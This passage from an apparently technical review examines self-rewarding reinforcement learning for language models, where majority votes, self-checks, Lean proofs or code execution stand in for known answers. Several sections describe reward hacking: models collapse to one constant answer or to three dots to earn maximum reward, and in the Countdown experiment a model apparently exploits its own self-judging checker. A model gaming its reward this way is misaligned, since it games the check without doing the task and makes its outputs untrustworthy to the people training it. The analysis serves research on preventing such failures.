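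A constant answer has a share of 1 under both wordings, so its harmonic mean is 1, the maximum. The reward for the rewritten version also favors constant answers because, as the paper defines it, the reward falls when the two wordings lead to different distributions of answers. The paper's text, however, describes this term as encouraging meaningfully different rewordings.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and gave every method the same number of responses. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.6% under plain voting to 69.6% under Self-Harmony for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but only from 79.0% to 80.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked and then fell substantially on three of the six benchmarks under plain voting, but on none under Self-Harmony. Replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary vote, while keeping the rewording, lowered accuracy on MATH-500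 by 1.2 points for the 4B model and 0.8 for the 8B model.

Co-rewarding, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses two wordings but swaps their labels, so the majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. A mistake that wins the vote under only one wording therefore earns no reward under that wording. A model that gives the same answer to every question still earns the maximum reward, because that answer wins both votes. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, training with Co-rewarding for ten passes over 7,500 MATH problems ended in text with very high token entropy. The method's accuracy relative to plain voting also varies. For Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues measured 15.8% with Co-rewarding and 24.2% with plain voting.

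CoVo, another method from 2025, measures agreement within the reasoning by checking, at intermediate points in a response, how likely the model is to give each of the group's final answers. A response gets a higher reward if its reasoning leads steadily toward its own answer and rarely toward another. A model that gives one answer to everything meets both conditions perfectly, because every intermediate point leads to that answer and the group contains no other. A faulty method that the model applies consistently also meets them perfectly.

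### Keeping the update away from the answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer* traces the collapse to the few tokens that make up the final answer. Its method, outcome-masked GRPO, still calculates the reward from the answers but doesn't train on those tokens:

1. Draw eight responses to a question.
2. Reward each response with its answer's share of the vote, plus 1 if it has a readable answer in a box.
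3. Calculate the advantages as in ordinary GRPO.
4. Apply them to every token except those inside the answer box.

To estimate the shares more reliably, the method also prompts the model with pairs of its own responses and asks for only a short final answer. Using every pair in both orders adds 56 answers to the original eight.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. For runs that collapsed late, it uses the best checkpoint, so it understates the difference at the end of training.

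| Model | Plain voting | Co-rewarding | Outcome-masked GRPO | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

When the researchers removed the mask and kept everything else, the collapse returned. They also tried letting the answer tokens receive part of the update. Training remained stable at a quarter of the usual weight, but accuracy declined slowly at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

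The mask also helped on open-ended writing tasks, where the researchers rewarded low entropy in the final text. Without the mask, the model soon responded to nearly every task with three dots. With it, quality fell at first and then recovered.

The paper also offers a proof that masking prevents a constant answer. The proof is correct that the update no longer contains a term that directly raises the probability of an answer token. The paper acknowledges that the answer still depends on the model's shared parameters, but concludes that the model can make its answers more consistent only by improving its reasoning. That doesn't follow, because reasoning can change without getting better. The mask covers only the contents of the box, so a sentence just before the box, such as "so the answer is 1", still receives the full update. A model could learn to write that sentence for every question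 and copy the number into the box.

To rule this out, the proof relies on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the proof, this penalty grows with the length of the reasoning, on the assumption that collapse changes a constant fraction of the tokens. But adding one sentence changes only a few tokens, however long the response is.

The penalty is also weak. Suppose the starting model writes the decisive token 1% of the time. Training it to always write that token adds $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the KL divergence. At the paper's coefficient of 0.005, this is a penalty of 0.023, while raising an answer's share of the vote from one half to 1 increases its reward by 0.5.

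Masking blocks the most direct way for a model to learn to give a constant answer, but a model that always answers 1 still gets the maximum reward.

Masking offers even less protection against wrong lock-in, because training still reinforces all the reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer. The paper reports one encouraging result. Of 3,795 questions that the model failed in all of its first eight attempts, it solved about 65% at least once during training. But this is a running total, which can rise through repeated sampling alone. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, the first eight all fail about two thirds of the time, yet 80 attempts include a success 98% of the time. The model's average accuracy on the same questions reached about 49%, also counted cumulatively, which is harder to attribute to luck. However, the model may not have had a stable wrong answer to these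 questions to begin with.

### How long the runs lasted

Of these repairs, only storing the labels in advance stops a constant answer from earning the maximum reward or close to it. The evidence for the others is experimental, and a short run can't show whether a repair prevents collapse or only delays it. A useful test has to run long enough for plain voting to fail under similar conditions.

| Repair | Training run | Plain voting | With the repair |
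|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third of DAPO | 3 passes, about 1,090 steps | declined after 400–600 steps on all of DAPO | no collapse |
| SCRL, 7B model | 10 passes over Minerva | accuracy fell sharply | no sharp fall |
| EVOL-RL, 4B model | 180 steps on MATH-500 | no collapse | no collapse |
| Co-rewarding | 10 passes over 7,500 MATH problems | collapsed | degenerated |
| Outcome-masked GRPO | 10 passes over the same problems | collapsed | stable |

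The EVOL-RL run shows that the method preserves more correct alternatives, but plain voting hadn't collapsed either, so the run doesn't show that the method prevents collapse. A test on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, lasted only 30 steps. Many other comparisons, including those for DARE and Self-Harmony, come from training on small test sets such as AIME 2024's 30 problems, and plain voting often remains stable on so few questions.

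Outcome-masked GRPO has the strongest evidence, because plain voting collapsed on the same model and data. Qwen3-14B-Base, which lost its gains under plain voting, also finished ten passes of outcome-masked GRPO at 80.3%, close to its peak of 80.6%.

Ten passes at 128 questions per step amount to about 74,000 question attempts, with eight responses each. The most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues, also on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, collapsed after about 70,000 attempts. The data and settings were different, so this doesn't predict when a masked run would fail, but it shows that a run of this length can look stable and still be heading for collapse.

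## Checks from outside the model

Rewarding agreement only when the majority answer passes an outside check changes the reward's maximum. Suppose responses earn a reward only if a proof checker confirms the majority answer. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on problems where 1 is correct. A model that consistently gives wrong answers earns nothing, as long as the checker makes no mistakes.

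An outside check works only if it determines the reward. If it only influences which answer wins the vote, a model whose answers all agree still gets the full reward, because no other answer can win.

### A vote, then a proof

In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues let the check decide. They use Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The model being trained gives eight responses, and their most common answer goes to three other models, each with 32 billion parameters:

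1. A translator turns the question and the proposed answer into a formal statement, with up to eight attempts.
2. A consistency checker compares the translations with the original and selects one that seems to have the same meaning.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof that Lean accepts.

If a proof succeeds, the rewards are the same as in plain voting. If none does, the answer may be wrong, or the translator or prover may have failed on a correct one. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the responses. For each losing response, let $z_i$ be the share of the other losing responses that give the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$ over the losing responses. The rewards are

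$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for a majority response,}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other response,}\end{cases}$$

with $c=0.01$. They always add up to zero within a group. The next table gives the resulting GRPO advantages for the earlier group of eight, with five votes for 12, two for 15 and one for 9.

| Result of the check | Each 12 | Each 15 | The 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
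| Proof found for 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| No proof found | −0.03 | +1.20 | −2.26 |

The fallback is a second vote among the losing answers. It barely penalizes the answer 12, strongly favours 15, and penalizes 9 more than plain voting does, even if 9 is correct. When one response disagrees with the other seven, the fallback exactly reverses plain voting, giving the dissenter +2.65 and each majority response −0.38. This helps if the majority is wrong but does harm if the majority is right and the prover has failed.

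A constant answer no longer earns the maximum reward, and neither does a consistently wrong one. But if all eight responses give the same unproved answer, each gets exactly zero reward and the model doesn't change. JURY-RL can therefore steer a model away from a wrong answer while its responses still differ, but not once they all agree on it.

### Results and cost of JURY-RL

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems for six passes. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across nine tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. The "proof only" column shows results for a version in which every response gets a reward of zero when no proof is found.

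| Model | Before training | Plain voting | Proof only | JURY-RL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched the gold reward. On five mathematics tests, it also solved more problems within several attempts. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 59.4% with JURY-RL, 55.4% with the gold reward, and 52.5% with plain voting.

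It is less clear how much of this comes from the proofs. For two of the three models, the fallback contributed more than the proofs alone did. Outcome-masked GRPO, which needs no prover, also came within 0.7 points of JURY-RL on each model, measured against the same baseline scores.

One comparison also suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer when no proof is found. As the formulas are written, this version is identical to plain voting, because it also rewards the majority answer when a proof is found. Yet it scored 28.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 4 and 7 points below plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the reinforcement of unverified answers, but plain voting reinforces the same answers. The gap must come from chance, the choice of checkpoint or some undescribed difference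 in the set-up.

The best evidence on stability comes from runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on test questions. On AIME 2024 and AMC, accuracy under plain voting rose slightly and then fell below its starting level, while JURY-RL kept improving for 400 steps.

A training step for the 7B model takes about 100 seconds with the gold reward. Checking 128 new answers with Lean adds about 200 seconds, and asking a 72B language model to judge them adds about 80. JURY-RL stores every result, so checking takes less time as answers repeat. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one didn't improve accuracy. In about 80% of the groups where the majority answer was wrong, no response was correct.

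### Errors in translation

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original question. Suppose a question asks for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, and the translation leaves out "smallest". Lean would then accept a proof for 24, although the correct answer is 12.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such errors get through. On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers the whole process accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the 72B judge accepted. The process accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. The researchers attribute the false acceptances to the translation and the consistency check, since Lean's own check is sound.

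They describe translation failures as harmless to precision, because a failed translation only triggers the fallback. This holds when the translator produces no valid statement, which happened on 4.6% of MATH-500 problems and a third of AIME 2025 problems, but a valid but wrong statement that passes the consistency check can reduce precision. On two outside test sets, only 80% to 82% of the translations that the checker approved were faithful. Storing results can make such an error worse, because a wrong answer that passes once will pass every time it wins the vote.

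Missed proofs seem to matter less. With a single proof attempt, the process accepted only about 30% of correct answers, but the trained model was about as accurate as with 16 attempts.

### Running code before the vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a check that needs fewer resources to change how votes are counted. For each response, a verifier model writes a short Python program to solve the problem. If the program's output equals the response's answer, that response gets five votes instead of one. Training then rewards every response that gives the answer with the most votes.

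In the group of eight, one verified response for 15 overturns the majority, since 15 then has six votes against five for 12. But a model that always gives the same answer still earns the maximum reward, whether or not any program confirms that answer.

The method beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics tests. Average gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest gain, from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, amounts to one and a half problems out of 30. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small Qwen model scored 52.1% before training. Plain voting lowered this to 48.6%, while checks with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

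The mathematics verifier was quite unreliable. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it accepted 59.1% of correct responses, but only 39.4% of the responses it accepted were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 73.3% imply that it also accepted about 23% of wrong responses. A correct response therefore counted for about 3.4 votes on average, and a wrong one for about 1.9. This difference can change the result of a close vote, which is why a noisy check can still help. Counting only the verified responses worked less well because it discards many correct ones.

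A weaker verifier, with half a billion parameters, lowered the average accuracy of a similarly small model to 14.3%, from 15.7% under plain voting. The verifier often failed to follow its instructions and wrote a program that just printed the response's answer. Such a program confirms any answer the model gives, so the extra votes add no new information.

### Training a verifier on the votes

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to answer questions and judge its own answers, with no outside tool. The model gives 32 responses to a question, then judges up to eight that support the majority answer. The question stays in training only if more than half of those judgements are favourable.

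The votes also provide the labels for training the judge. The judge earns a reward for calling the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect, and the training examples include equal numbers of each. When the judge calls a response incorrect, the model tries to revise it and earns a reward if the revision matches the majority answer.

After two passes over MATH, first-attempt accuracy averaged over four tests was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than under plain voting. With revision it was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher. Some of the gain may come from a looser limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, which the plain-voting runs did not have.

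For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong answers the judge caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. If 30% of majority answers are wrong, catching half of them lowers the error rate among the remaining questions to about 18%. An untrained judge did not improve on plain voting, with an accuracy of 64.6% on MATH-500 compared with 65.1%.

The judge can collapse too. When Pan and colleagues combined voting with an existing self-correction method that didn't balance the two kinds of example, the judge came to reject nearly everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. In another run, the model judged without first writing out its reasoning, and its judgements shrank to just "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong".

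### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as $25+3\times7$. If each number appears once, there are 192 ways to write an expression with three numbers and 7,680 with four. Checking a proposed solution takes only two or three operations.

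He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct, and that judgment served as the reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped, which they interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward rose throughout. Both models became more accurate than when trained with a certainty reward.

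Even with reward accuracy above 0.5, many verdicts can be wrong, and the experiment didn't include majority voting. The outcome also depended on the checking prompt. The base 1.7B model improved with only one of the two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the model itself decides it, without a calculator or other program. A model that approves every solution would therefore earn the maximum reward. The external part is the puzzle, which gives each question its own numbers and target. This makes a constant answer easy to reject, as long as the model can still do simple arithmetic and reports the result.

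### Whether the same model can provide outside evidence

A check adds outside evidence if its result depends on something other than the model's parameters. When a model writes a Python program to check its own answer, the model chooses the method, but the interpreter does the arithmetic. The program can therefore expose calculation errors, but not a misreading of the question if the program repeats it.

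Liao and colleagues compared the two arrangements on AIME 2024:

| Who writes the checking program | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (plain voting) | 15.8 | 13.3 | 36.4 |
| The model being trained | 16.7 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| A separate 1.5B coding model | 20.8 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

The separate model solves only 1.7% of AIME problems itself, so it probably didn't help by being better at mathematics. For the two larger models, it made little difference which model wrote the program. This suggests that running the code provided most of the benefit, at least for models that can write working programs.

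CoVerRL has no such outside part. The model can find errors by rereading its finished argument, so its judgement can add information to the vote. But the judge shares the generator's parameters and learns what counts as correct from the generator's votes. A model that always answers 1 and always approves that answer would receive the maximum reward in both roles. Pan and colleagues' results show that self-judgement can improve the labels while the two roles still disagree, but the reward does not prevent them from agreeing on a mistake.

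### Adding a few known answers

Training can also include some questions with known answers. If a share $f$ of the questions are labelled this way and the constant answer is right on 2.4% of those, as in the earlier example, a collapsed model earns an average reward of $1-0.976f$. This is about 0.76 when a quarter of the questions are labelled. When only 1% are labelled, it is 0.99, so the penalty for collapse is small.

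A model could also earn the maximum reward while getting the labelled questions right and all the others wrong. As with the spot checks discussed earlier, labels protect the other questions only through what the model learns from the labelled ones. The labels also have to take effect while some of the model's responses to the labelled questions are still right.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, tested such mixtures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

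| Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Reward on the unlabelled questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | majority vote | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | none | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | majority vote | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | none | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | none | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 labelled questions alone worked better than training with voting on 45,000 questions, and adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with plain voting brought no benefit. TRAPO instead selects which unlabelled questions to use. It first trains only on the labelled questions and records, for every question, how the share of matching responses changes from pass to pass. It then adds the unlabelled questions whose records are most similar to those of the labelled ones.

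An obvious weakness of this selection is that the share of responses matching the majority rises whether the model is settling on a wrong answer or learning a correct one. Yang and colleagues still found that the resemblance predicted accuracy well on the unlabelled questions. They say that TRAPO with 4,000 labels beat training on all 45,000 labels on every test, but their table shows it behind on AIME 2024 and AMC.

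On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TRAPO kept improving with a partly labelled set. This is direct evidence that training on such a set can prevent collapse, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of TRAPO's selection. The main experiments used at least 1,000 labels, a quarter or more of the data, so they don't show how few would be enough.

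Later methods try to get more from each label. *GeoMin* (2026) uses a small labelled set to filter the unlabelled questions, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses which questions are worth paying someone to label. Earlier, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) recommended putting a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch to keep a network from overfitting to its own wrong predictions.

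### Questions without a cheap check

An answer is easiest to check when it contains the evidence for its own correctness. Anyone can test a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at a few points, even if finding it was hard. Countdown solutions and complete formal proofs also contain what is needed to check them.

A bare final answer, such as 204 for the number of arrangements that satisfy some condition, often gives a checker nothing to work with except the original problem. Answers to questions about a maximum are only partly easy to check. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks for the largest value of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ when $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. Substituting $x=8$ and $y=6$ gives 1,152, the correct answer, but showing that no other values give more requires a proof. Lean accepted such a proof, while the 72B judge reached a wrong conclusion through its own reasoning.

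Running tests on a program takes little effort, but a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. It may take years before a forecast can be checked. Yang and colleagues name medicine and finance as fields where correct answers are scarce or expensive because they require specialists. There is no agreed procedure for checking the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so people still have to judge at least some of those answers themselves.
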